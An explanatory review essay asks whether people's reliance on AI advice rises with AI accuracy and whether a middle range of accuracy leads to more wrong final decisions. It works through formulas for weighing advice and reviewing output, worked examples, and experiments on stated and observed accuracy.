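# Does reliance on AI advice rise with AI accuracy, and is there a dangerous middle range of accuracy?

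## The claim of a dangerous middle range

Reliance on AI is the degree to which people's decisions follow an AI system's output. Researchers study it because AI systems make errors, and the usual safeguard is a person who has the last word. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the European Union's AI Act treats human oversight as a main protection against harm, and that chatbot companies tell users to check important answers. That protection depends on people checking. A more accurate AI makes fewer errors, but people also have less reason to check its output. Whether more accurate AI always leads to fewer wrong decisions depends on which effect is larger.

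One well-known view is that greater accuracy can make things worse before it makes them better. Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency*, an entry on a now-closed site of explanatory articles about mathematics and AI safety, illustrates this with a robotic car. If the car makes the correct decision 99% of the time, its owner has to grab the steering wheel every day, and so stays alert and in practice. If the car is right 100% of the time, the owner relaxes and nothing bad happens. But at 99.99%, the owner needs to step in on only about one day in a hundred, finds watching unrewarding, stops paying attention and gets rusty at driving. After a couple of months the car crashes. The name is a play on the "uncanny valley", the range in which a robot looks human enough to disturb people but not human enough to please them. The entry dates from about 2015 or earlier, judging by a comment on LessWrong's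 copy of it.

The middle case in this example is a car that errs once in ten thousand decisions, which would count as excellent in most settings. A dangerous middle range need not be near 50%, as long as both lower and higher accuracy are safer.

The mathematician John D. Cook illustrated the idea with household electricity in *The valley of medium reliability* (2018). Cook's power fails often enough that the house has candles and flashlights. Cook argues that the danger comes when the supply is good enough that nobody prepares for an outage with serious consequences. Cook says GPS navigation followed this pattern. People first treated its directions as suggestions, then it improved a little and became dangerous because they trusted it when they shouldn't have. Now it is much better and less dangerous. Cook concludes that safety "might dip down before going up" as reliability rises, and expects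 this of AI in particular because AI failures get stranger as they get rarer. For example, a small sticker on a stop sign can lead a vision system to classify the sign as a frog.

These stories describe more than one problem. Arbital's driver fails to notice an error, or notices it and can no longer correct it. A household without candles notices the power cut at once but has stopped preparing for one, so each cut does more harm. Cook also mentions people who go without insurance in places where floods are possible but have not yet happened. That example compares different households at one moment rather than following a system as it improves. None of the stories includes measurements.

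Mitchell and colleagues trace the worry to the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness decay, so the operator is least prepared when most needed. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warned that people might stop fact-checking once AI is accurate often enough. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on supervising AI output where mistakes are costly, adds that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors, so checking very accurate output can cost more than checking poor output.

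The opposing claim is that reliance rises only slowly with accuracy, and that people already follow a less accurate AI much of the time. On this view, each gain in accuracy prevents more errors than the extra reliance causes, so wrong decisions become steadily rarer across the whole range of accuracy.

There is evidence that reliance responds only weakly to accuracy. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five had failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, a drop of 6 cents from the fewest failures to the most. Someone who expected the same success rate on the new diagrams and cared only about expected winnings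 would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents. The comparison is rough because participants wrote their own prompts for the new diagrams and may have doubted their own skill, and because bidding for a tool is different from accepting its answer.

According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect …* (2007), people depend less on a diagnostic aid as its reliability falls, but may keep depending on it below about 75% reliability, where they would do better to ignore it. If this sluggish adjustment is the general pattern, the harm is concentrated among bad systems rather than those in the middle range. In the experiment in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), people were more accurate with a high-reliability aid than with a low-reliability aid or none, but only when the task was difficult.

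### Terms

Take an email program that labels 100 messages as genuine or fraudulent, and an owner who makes the final call on each.

**AI accuracy** (*a*) is the share of cases in which the AI's output is correct. If the program labels 80 of 100 messages correctly, *a* is 0.80 and its error rate, *e* = 1 − *a*, is 0.20. **Human-alone accuracy** (*h*) is the share of cases the person gets right without the AI. If the owner would label 70 of the 100 correctly, *h* is 0.70.

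**Reliance** (*r*) is the share of cases in which the person's final answer follows the AI. If the owner goes along with 88 of the 100 labels, *r* is 0.88. Reliance is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and people can rely on something they don't trust. For example, a driver who distrusts a navigation app but has no map will still follow it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and argue for keeping the measures separate, because a high trust rating does not show whether people followed the AI in the right cases.

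**Over-reliance** is following the AI when it is wrong, and **under-reliance** is rejecting it when it is right. Suppose the owner accepts 12 of the program's 20 wrong labels and rejects 4 of its 80 right ones. Over-reliance is then 60% (12/20) and under-reliance is 5% (4/80). *From Text to Trust* (2025) also computes over-reliance as a fraction of the cases in which the AI erred.

The **final error rate** (*E*) is the share of cases that are wrong after the person has decided. With only two possible labels, the owner makes 12 errors by accepting bad labels and 4 by rejecting good ones, so *E* is 0.16. This is lower than the error rate of the program alone (0.20) or the owner alone (0.30), even though the owner's rate of over-reliance seems alarming.

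**Calibrated reliance** changes with AI accuracy as much as the change in accuracy warrants. For example, a calibrated person relies on a weather app in a town where it is usually right, but looks at the sky in a town where it often fails. Calibration does not mean following an 80%-accurate AI in 80% of cases. An email owner who could not tell the program's correct labels from its incorrect ones would do best to accept them all, since the program is right more often than the owner. **Discrimination** is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice case by case, and a person needs it to do better than accepting everything.

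People's reliance on an AI can fail to track its accuracy when they don't find out whether its advice was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and on the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they relied on the always-right chatbot 38% of the time and on the always-wrong one 48% of the time.

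Researchers count over-reliance differently, which makes numbers from different studies hard to compare. Under the older convention, a person who starts with a wrong answer and gets the same wrong answer from the AI counts as over-relying. A newer convention, which Raees and Papangelis found in 10 of their 22 studies, excludes this case because the AI didn't change the person's answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams playing with AI help, counts over-reliance only when the team was right at first. By that measure, the AI misled teams 1.7% of the time, while teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from it.

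Plain agreement is also a flawed measure of reliance, because it can rise with the AI's accuracy even when the AI has no influence. For example, a person who ignores the AI and answers 80% of two-option questions correctly will agree with a 60%-accurate AI on 56% of questions and with a 90%-accurate AI on 74%, if the person and the AI err independently.

The final error rate falls **monotonically** if it never increases as AI accuracy rises. A "dangerous middle range" means, precisely, an **interior error peak**, a level of AI accuracy at which the final error rate is higher than at some lower accuracy and at some higher accuracy.

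### Weighing advice and reviewing output

Most experiments on reliance study people who weigh advice against an answer of their own. For example, you think the noise in your car is the brakes, an app's diagnosis is a wheel bearing, and you decide between them. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had participants answer first and then see the AI's answer. The person's own answer works as a partial check, since a disagreement means that the person or the AI is wrong. But the person can also make the outcome worse by keeping a wrong answer when the AI's is right.

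In much work with generative AI, a person receives a finished draft, such as a letter or a piece of code, and has to approve it or send it back. The reviewer often has no answer of their own to compare it with. Over-reliance then means approving a draft that contains an error, and under-reliance means sending back a sound one. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, point out that long drafts and multi-step plans require the reviewer to judge whether the AI's approach was sensible, as well as whether the outcome is right. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, make reviewing harder still. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who face more intermediate actions than they can read and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

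The central quantity in the review situation is the **miss rate** (*m*), the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer fails to catch. If the manager's letters contain ten errors and four get through, *m* is 0.40. An error can get through because the reviewer didn't check or because they checked and missed it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) separates the steps, since a user may doubt an answer without checking it or check it without finding the error. Higher accuracy could plausibly make people check less often without making them worse at checking, at least for a time.

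Field-like data on how people review AI output are suggestive but hard to interpret. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people tested AI systems for failures with help from agents that flagged problems and drafted the reports. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-written reports unedited. This suggests complacency, but the reports may simply have been good, and only a separate judgement of their quality could settle the question. For much generative work, that judgement is itself open to dispute. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) notes that experiments on reliance score acceptance against an assumed correct answer, which a lesson plan does not have.

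### Wrong when the AI is wrong, and wrong overall

People who argue about the dangerous middle range often confuse two error rates: how often a person is wrong when the AI is wrong, and how often the person is wrong overall. Striking results are usually about the first.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a much-cited experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. Wrong suggestions can therefore greatly reduce even experienced readers' accuracy, but the number of patients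 a real system would harm also depends on how often it errs. At the experiment's rate of 30 wrong suggestions per 100 mammograms, inexperienced readers would misrate about 24 of those 30. At a rate of one per 100, they would misrate at most one such mammogram, even if they always accepted the suggestion.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of X-ray interpretation, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points where the AI was wrong and rose by 13.0 points where it was right, for an overall gain of 4.4 points. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that reviewers doing legal work followed some incorrect recommendations, but the gains from correct ones also outweighed the losses.

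Those studies compare people with and without an AI, while the dispute here is about a better AI against a worse one. In that comparison, the share of the AI's errors that people miss can rise while the share of final results that are wrong falls. Suppose an AI processes 1,000 invoices at 90% accuracy and a clerk misses 30 of its 100 errors. A new version reaches 98%, the clerk checks less carefully, and 14 of the 20 remaining errors get through. The clerk's miss rate has risen from 30% to 70%, but the number of wrong invoices has fallen from 30 to 14. A study that measured only the miss rate would make the new version look worse.

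People also don't always become less vigilant when a system is more reliable. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) found that participants accepted more correct advice from a high-reliability system than from a low-reliability one, and rejected incorrect advice equally well from both. Earlier studies had typically found that people accepted more bad advice from the more reliable system.

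Vigilance must fall much more in Arbital's car example than in the clerk example for higher accuracy to make the outcome worse. Going from 99% to 99.99% accuracy cuts the car's errors a hundredfold, so the more accurate car crashes more often only if its owner becomes more than a hundred times as likely to miss each error.

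## How final error depends on accuracy and reliance

The clerk and car examples each compare two levels of AI accuracy. Comparing all levels requires two formulas, one for people who weigh advice and one for people who review output. Each gives an exact condition under which a more accurate AI leads to more wrong decisions.

### Weighing advice

Suppose a person has an answer of their own in every case, and either adopts the AI's answer or keeps their own. They adopt the AI's answer in a share *r* of cases, and there they are wrong as often as the AI is, 1 − *a*. In the remaining cases they are wrong as often as they would be alone, 1 − *h*. Adding the two gives the final error rate:

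*E* = *r*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *h*)

This assumes that the person has no discrimination, so the AI's accuracy and their own are each the same in the cases where they follow the AI as in the cases where they don't. It also assumes that *h* doesn't change with the AI's accuracy. Neither assumption is quite true of real people, but they make a simple baseline.

When the person and the AI agree, the final answer is the same whichever one the person follows, so researchers can estimate *r* from disagreements alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human one.

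The formula is easier to read when rearranged:

*E* = (1 − *h*) + *r*(*h* − *a*)

The first term is the person's own error rate. The second, the AI's contribution, is reliance multiplied by the gap in accuracy. The AI adds errors if it is less accurate than the person and removes them if it is more accurate. The final error rate lies between the person's and the AI's.

Now let the AI improve slightly. The advice that the person already follows gets better, which lowers *E* at the rate *r*. But reliance may also change, at a rate *r*′(*a*), and each additional case in which the person follows the AI changes *E* by *h* − *a*. The final error rate therefore rises only where

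*r*′(*a*)(*h* − *a*) > *r*(*a*)

If reliance never falls as accuracy rises, the left side can be positive only when *h* is greater than *a*. A peak can then occur only while the AI is less accurate than the person. Once the AI is more accurate, further improvement never adds errors.

Even below that point, a more accurate AI increases final error only if reliance grows fast. Suppose a loan officer judges 80% of applications correctly alone. When the AI is 50% accurate, improving it raises the officer's error rate only if reliance grows by more than about 3% of its current level for each percentage point of AI accuracy. That threshold is 10% per point when the AI is 70% accurate and 100% per point when it is 79% accurate. The threshold rises because following the AI adds fewer errors as its accuracy approaches the officer's.

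Two such officers each have *h* = 0.80. The abrupt officer nearly ignores a poor AI but relies heavily on a mediocre one. The steady officer follows the AI about half the time, and this rate changes little as the AI's accuracy rises.

| AI accuracy | Abrupt officer's reliance | Abrupt officer's final error | Steady officer's reliance | Steady officer's final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 23% | 0.50 | 35% |
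| 70% | 0.90 | 29% | 0.55 | 25.5% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 10.5% | 0.60 | 14% |

The abrupt officer's final error peaks at a middle level of AI accuracy, 70%. As the AI's accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, an officer's accuracy lead over it shrinks from 30 points to 10, so error rises only if reliance more than triples. The abrupt officer's reliance grows ninefold. The steady officer's cannot triple, because it starts at 0.50 and can't exceed 1. No officer who follows the 50% AI in more than a third of cases can do worse with the 70% AI, however much their trust grows. Whether there is a dangerous middle range therefore depends as much on how far people follow inaccurate systems as on how far they follow accurate ones.

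Rising reliance is neither necessary nor sufficient for error to fall steadily as accuracy rises. The abrupt officer's reliance rises at every step, but error still peaks. At any constant reliance above zero, error falls in a straight line as accuracy rises, and it can fall steadily even if reliance drops a little. For example, an officer whose reliance went from 0.60 to 0.55 to 0.50 would have error rates of 38%, 25.5% and 15%. Evidence that people rely more on a better AI is therefore not enough to establish what happens to their errors, which depends on how quickly reliance rises and where it starts.

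Errors can also be high even when they fall steadily as AI accuracy rises. With the 50% AI, the steady officer is wrong in 35% of cases, against 20% working alone. With the 90% AI, the steady officer makes more mistakes than the abrupt one by rejecting too much good advice. Although the abrupt officer's error rate has a peak, it is lower than the steady officer's at two of the three accuracy levels.

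An officer who could not tell good advice from bad would do best to ignore the AI until it reached 80% accuracy and always follow it after that. Their error rate would stay at 20% until the AI passed 80% accuracy, then fall to 10% when the AI reached 90%. This policy involves the largest possible jump in reliance, from zero to one, but the jump raises error only if it comes too early. An officer who switches to full reliance when the AI is 70% accurate sees their error rate rise from 20% to 30%. One who switches too late, when the AI is 90% accurate, stays at 20% until the switch and then drops to 10%.

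How abruptly people's reliance changes is an empirical question, but a sharp change can be rational. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose when to delegate and how hard to check the output. In this model, arbitrarily small differences in workers' ability to verify output can lead to sharply different behaviour.

### When reliance or skill falls

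Error can also peak after the AI has become more accurate than the person, if people rely on it less as it improves. Suppose an officer follows an 85% accurate AI in 90% of cases, a 90% accurate version in only 30% because its mistakes look absurd, and a 98% accurate version in 90%. The error rates are 15.5%, 17% and 3.8%. The peak in the middle has the opposite cause to the one in Arbital's story. The officer is too suspicious of the AI, so a warning to be more vigilant would raise the error rate.

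Assuming a fixed *h* rules out another way that error could peak. Arbital's driver gets rusty, so *h* may fall as *a* rises. Under this formula, each point of lost skill adds 1 − *r* points of error, because skill matters only in the cases that people still decide for themselves. Lost skill therefore raises error most for people who often overrule the AI. At a constant reliance of 0.50, error rises when the person loses more than one point of skill for each point the AI gains. For example, if the AI goes from 80% to 90% while the officer slips from 80% to 60%, the error rate rises from 20% to 25%. At a constant reliance of 0.90, the officer would have to lose more than nine points for each point the AI gains.

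The formula also depends on what people do when they reject advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) derives a different one for decisions with two options, where overriding the AI means choosing the other option. If people can't tell right advice from wrong, their overrides are correct in 1 − *a* of cases rather than *h*, because the other option is right only when the AI is wrong. Such a person who follows 70% of the recommendations of a 70%-accurate AI is right 58% of the time. The loan officer, with the same reliance on the same AI, would be right 73% of the time, because the officer falls back on an informed judgement.

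This difference matters for the claim that, if reliance stays constant, error must fall as the AI improves. Someone who contradicted the AI at random in 70% of two-option cases would get worse as it improved, going from 42% correct with a 70% accurate AI to 34% with a 90% accurate one. People who reject advice usually have some reason to prefer their own answer, so the version with *h* seems closer to most of the situations considered here. But "constant reliance" must then refer to how often people adopt the AI's answer over their own, rather than how often they agree with it.

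### Accuracy against reliance at a fixed AI accuracy

Graphs of accuracy against reliance often have a hump in the middle, but this hump is not evidence about the dangerous middle range. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) proves that such a hump exists under fairly general conditions. In its model, a worker chooses an answer with some degree of confidence, then sees the AI's recommendation and switches to it if that confidence is below a cutoff.

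Workers rely on the AI more when they set a higher confidence cutoff for keeping their own answers. At first they give up only guesses, and final accuracy rises. Once the cutoff passes the AI's own accuracy, each further switch gives up an answer that was more likely to be right than the AI's, and final accuracy falls. Final accuracy therefore follows an inverted U that peaks where the cutoff equals the AI's accuracy. The worker's confidence provides the discrimination that the basic formula leaves out. Without it, final accuracy would change linearly with reliance, rising if the AI is better than the worker and falling if it is worse.

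Suppose a worker's confidence is spread evenly between 60% and 100% and is always justified, so that *h* is again 0.80. The table gives the worker's final accuracy.

| Reliance | With a 70% AI | With a 90% AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 25% | 81.3% | 86.3% |
| 75% | 76.3% | 91.3% |
| 100% | 70.0% | 90.0% |

Each column is an inverted U for a single level of AI accuracy, so no column alone can show whether a better AI leads to more errors. That requires comparing columns and knowing the worker's reliance in each. At any fixed reliance above zero, the worker makes fewer errors with a better AI, so error rises only if reliance changes enough to outweigh this improvement. For example, a worker who follows the 70% AI in a quarter of cases has an error rate of about 19%. If the worker then followed a 75% AI in every case, the error rate would rise to 25%. It would fall to 10% with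 a 90% AI followed in every case. Discrimination therefore doesn't rule out a peak, because people might stop discriminating when the AI gets slightly better.

Almog's experiment covers part of the rising side of one inverted U, where more reliance improves final accuracy. Almog hired 450 freelancers to identify blurred images, showed them recommendations from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and let them switch to its answer. The freelancers were right 55.3% of the time before seeing the recommendations. Those whose reliance was private switched on 30.5% of all images and ended up 79.1% accurate. When an evaluator who influenced rehiring could see how often they switched, freelancers switched on 26.2% of images and ended up 76.4% accurate. Both groups would have reached 85% by accepting every recommendation.

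The experiment had only one level of AI accuracy, so it doesn't directly test whether error peaks as AI improves, but it does provide a check on the advice formula. Workers whose reliance was private switched to the AI's answer in 64% of disagreements. If they had been unable to tell good advice from bad, switching that often would have made them about 74% accurate, so choosing when to switch added about five points. Workers who switched less because an evaluator was watching did not choose any better. When Almog randomly cancelled enough of the private group's switches to match the watched group's reliance, the private group's gain from AI assistance fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost the same as the watched group's actual gain of 20.3.

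The AI's error rate limits how much discrimination between correct and wrong advice can affect final accuracy. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, considered a person who follows two-thirds of the advice of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. The person could be right in every case by rejecting only wrong advice, or in just a third of cases by rejecting only correct advice. Schoeffer and colleagues showed that for two-option decisions, at a given level of reliance, the gap between the best and worst possible final accuracy is at most twice the AI's error rate. That maximum is 60 percentage points for an AI that is 70% accurate, 20 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. With a very accurate AI, final accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how often people override it, rather than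 on which advice they override.

### Reviewing output

When a person reviews a draft instead of weighing advice, an error reaches the final result if the AI makes it and the reviewer fails to catch it:

*E* = *e* × *m*

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, apply this formula to people who label data with AI help, where the chance of catching an error depends on their effort. They are mainly concerned that paying for this effort becomes more expensive as errors get rarer.

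The final error rate is the AI's error rate multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate, so when the AI improves, the final error rate rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the AI's error rate shrinks. If an update halves the AI's errors, the reviewer has to become more than twice as likely to miss each one before the final error rate goes up. The miss rate can't exceed 100%, so *E* can never exceed *e*, and the two are equal when the reviewer misses every error.

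Together, these facts limit how much harm complacency can do. In the earlier invoice example, the clerk missed 30 errors per 1,000 invoices with the old system, and the new system made only 20. Even if the clerk had stopped checking, fewer errors would have remained. Complacency is most dangerous when the reviewer used to catch nearly every error, because a reviewer who misses 1% of errors can become 100 times as likely to miss them, while one who misses 30% can become at most 3.3 times as likely.

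In Arbital's story, the 99% car is safer than the 99.99% car only if its owner catches nearly all of its errors. The 99% car makes 100 errors for every one that the 99.99% car makes. If the owner of the 99.99% car never checks, the owner of the 99% car has to catch more than 99% of its errors. If the owner of the 99.99% car catches half the errors, the owner of the 99% car has to catch more than 99.5%.

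This is demanding but not absurd. The 99% car in Arbital's story makes an error that its owner must correct about once a day, so an owner who catches exactly 99% of its errors crashes about once in 100 days. Most drivers would do better than that if the errors were obvious and left time to react, such as a slow drift out of the lane. The story is much less convincing for errors that are hard to see. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images for which the AI's suggestion was wrong, so an AI that made half as many errors would lead to fewer such misreadings even if the radiologists accepted every suggestion.

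Some errors are nearly impossible to catch by review. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI in legal work, separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the draft leaves out. A lawyer can look up a citation, but nothing in the draft points to the missing precedent, and finding it means redoing the research. If a fifth of errors are of this kind, even the most careful reader has a miss rate of at least 20%, which can grow at most fivefold. Omissions raise the final error rate, but they also make a peak less likely, because the reviewer was never catching those errors.

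### Constant error and sudden stops

Final error stays the same when the miss rate grows by the same factor as the AI's error rate shrinks. Lijo (2026) derived this result in *Counting the Bandages* for a reviewer who weighs time spent checking against the cost of letting an error through. Each extra minute of checking is likely to reveal less than the one before, so the reviewer does best to stop once the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error has fallen to a certain threshold. That threshold depends on the costs of checking, repair and failure, but not on how good the AI is.

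In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and a missed error results in 600 lost minutes. The threshold AI error rate, below which the reviewer stops checking, is then about 0.85%. If the AI errs in 10% of drafts, the reviewer checks each for about 12 minutes and misses 8.5% of the errors. If it errs in 2%, the reviewer checks each for about 4 minutes and misses 42%. Either way, 0.85% of the drafts go out with an error in them. Above the threshold, a more accurate AI saves time but doesn't lower the final error rate. Below it, the final error rate falls with the AI's.

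This case is so finely balanced that small changes to the model can produce a peak in final error. Lijo also considered a reviewer who stops at the first error found instead of always reading for the planned time. The share of drafts that go out wrong is then 0.60% when the AI errs in 30% of drafts, 0.77% when it errs in 10% and 0.84% when it errs in 2%. As the AI improves, final error rises slightly before it falls, even though the reviewer behaves sensibly throughout.

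An abrupt stop in checking produces a much larger peak. If an editor catches every error while the AI errs in at least 2% of drafts, but stops reading as soon as it does better, the final error rate jumps from zero to just under 2%, then falls as the AI improves further. Lijo found similar all-or-nothing checking in an experiment, though the reviewers were AI models rather than people. They switched between checking and not checking when the error rate they were told was near the point where checking stopped being worthwhile.

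### Correct output wrongly changed

A reviewer can also spoil correct work. If *w* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes, the full formula is

*E* = *e* × *m* + *a* × *w*

If a reviewer sometimes introduces mistakes, the final error rate can exceed the AI's. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 letters and gets 990 right. A reviewer catches five of the ten errors but introduces a mistake into 1% of the correct letters. About 15 letters go out wrong, compared with ten without review. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct letters to spoil, so even a low rate of introduced mistakes, *w*, can outweigh the benefit of review.

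Complacency also has an upside, because people who check less do less damage to correct work. Suppose an AI's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, and the share of its errors that a reviewer misses rises from 20% to 50%. Missed errors then rise from 20 to 25 per 1,000 letters. If the reviewer also goes from spoiling 3% of the correct letters to spoiling 1%, spoiled letters fall from 27 to about 10. The total falls from 47 to about 35, even though missed errors alone look like the start of a peak.

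The full formula applies to advice as well. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) lists all eight combinations of a right or wrong human judgement, AI judgement and final decision. Four of the eight end in a wrong decision. In two of these, which belong to *m*, the AI is wrong and the person either adopts its advice or already agreed with it. In the other two, which belong to *w*, the AI is right but the person either sticks to a wrong answer or abandons a right one. Campagner and colleagues link the last case to extreme distrust of algorithms.

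Their analysis of seven clinical case studies found what they call a "dominance trap". When the AI is much more accurate than the clinicians, they correct it less, and the combination may no longer beat the AI alone. This can happen without an increase in errors, so it is different from a dangerous middle range of accuracy. Suppose a doctor is right 93% of the time with an AI that is 90% accurate, and 97% of the time with one that is 97% accurate. The doctor adds nothing to the second AI's accuracy, but the share of wrong decisions still falls from 7% to 3%.

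## Does reliance rise with accuracy?

Whether final error can peak depends on how fast reliance rises as an AI improves. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that measure how much people rely on AIs of different accuracy. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people bid for a chance to win 50 cents. As the tool's failure rate rose from 10% to 30% to 50%, the expected value of that chance fell by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents, from 27 to 24 to 21.

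The rules rewarded honest bids. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much used the tool and paid the drawn price rather than their own bid. Participants knew the failure rate. They earned 10 cents each time they correctly predicted whether an attempt would succeed, and they saw a summary of the results before bidding.

Even so, a bid is only a rough measure of how accurate someone thinks a tool is. People who dislike risk bid less than a gamble is worth on average. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so they could fail even with a good tool. Someone who expected to write a workable prompt 60% of the time would have bid 27 cents for the best tool, 21 for the middle one and 15 for the worst. The first figure matches the real bid, but the last is 6 cents too low. Doubts about prompting would lower the bids and narrow the gaps between them, but they don't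 explain why people offered so much for a tool that failed half the time.

Prior beliefs might explain the three average bids, which match what someone would offer if they gave the ten attempts a weight of 30% and otherwise assumed a success rate of about 39%. Ten attempts are a small sample, so using earlier experience isn't obviously a mistake. But short experiments may therefore understate how far people adjust once they know a system well.

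### Accuracy that people are told

People can learn how accurate an AI is from a stated figure, such as a test score, or from watching it work. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) studied both by asking participants to predict, with a model's help, whether someone would want to see a date again. According to the summary in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), participants who received no accuracy figure agreed with the model in about 75% of final decisions. When they had first disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 30% of the time. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% made no difference, and a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% raised agreement only to about 80%.

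Agreement rates understate the response, because people and the model often gave the same answer anyway. The figures for people who weren't told the model's accuracy imply that they initially disagreed with it in about 36% of cases. If that share stayed the same, 80% agreement means that people switched in about 44% of disagreements instead of 30%. The change is real but modest, given that the model supposedly errs only once in ten or twenty cases.

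Halfway through, participants saw how well the model had actually done, and this cancelled out the effect of the accuracy figure they had read at the start.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, also found that stated accuracy had a detectable but very small effect on behaviour, accounting for less than 1% of the variation in how often people agreed with a model or switched to its answer. It accounted for 3.5% of the variation in how much they said they trusted the model, so a questionnaire on trust would have exaggerated its effect on behaviour. Both stated and observed accuracy generally influenced people's willingness to follow the model more than the model's confidence in its predictions did.

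The response may be weak because people don't grasp what a percentage means in practice. He et al. tested this with 281 people who decided whether to approve ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read both the accuracy figure and a comparison, for example that the system was right about as often as a five-day weather forecast, or about as often as French trains run on time. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with the AI or switched to its answer.

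Participants made the right final decision in 52% of cases, but would have been right in 70% if they had accepted every recommendation. The comparisons seem to have made decisions worse, since the group that read them was right in 48% of cases, against 54% and 55% in the other two groups. He and colleagues suspect that people overestimated their own ability at the task, so understanding the AI's accuracy better didn't help.

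This experiment tested only one stated accuracy level, so it can't show how reliance changes as accuracy rises. Its result is compatible with Yin and colleagues' finding of no effect until the stated accuracy was well above 70%.

Another possible explanation is that people change their behaviour only when a stated accuracy figure surprises them. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* supports this explanation with an experiment on lie detection.

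Participants in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) could switch to the guess of a low-, medium- or high-quality AI, and they switched more often the more accurate they expected it to be. Without accuracy figures, they overestimated the accuracy of the two weaker AIs and judged the best one about right. Disclosing the true figures reduced reliance on the weaker AIs and left reliance on the best unchanged. Reliance therefore rose more steeply with accuracy when participants knew the accuracy. If the participants in the loan experiment already assumed that the AI was right about three-quarters of the time, reading "75%" would have given them no reason to change how much they relied on it.

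Stated accuracy figures seem to affect reliance even less as people gain experience with an aid. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a University of Michigan dissertation, describes an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which people worked for two or four days with an aid that was 75% reliable. Some first read that the aid was more or less reliable than it was, but this did not change how much they depended on it. In Schuler's own experiments, people given accurate figures adjusted only slightly faster than people who had to work out the aid's reliability for themselves.

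### Accuracy that people observe

Reliance responds more clearly to accuracy when people get feedback on many decisions. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022), 132 people sorted 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears, bicycles and ovens. Each person worked with one of three image classifiers: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. People saw the classifier's suggestion beside the photograph in three-quarters of the trials and the correct answer after every trial.

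In two closely related experiments by the same laboratory, with 60 and 75 participants, people did better with help from any of three classifiers, even the one that was less accurate than they were. They gained more from the more accurate classifiers and were also more likely to adopt their advice. Participants' average accuracy with help from the worst, middle and best classifier was 57%, 62% and 68% in one experiment and 56%, 61% and 65% in the other. Error therefore fell with each increase in classifier accuracy, but three levels of accuracy are too few to rule out a peak in error between them.

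The task suited the participants unusually well. Most people are experts at recognising everyday objects and know when a picture is too blurred for them to judge. Participants also learned after each trial whether they and the AI had been right, which rarely happens to someone who asks a chatbot for medical or legal advice.

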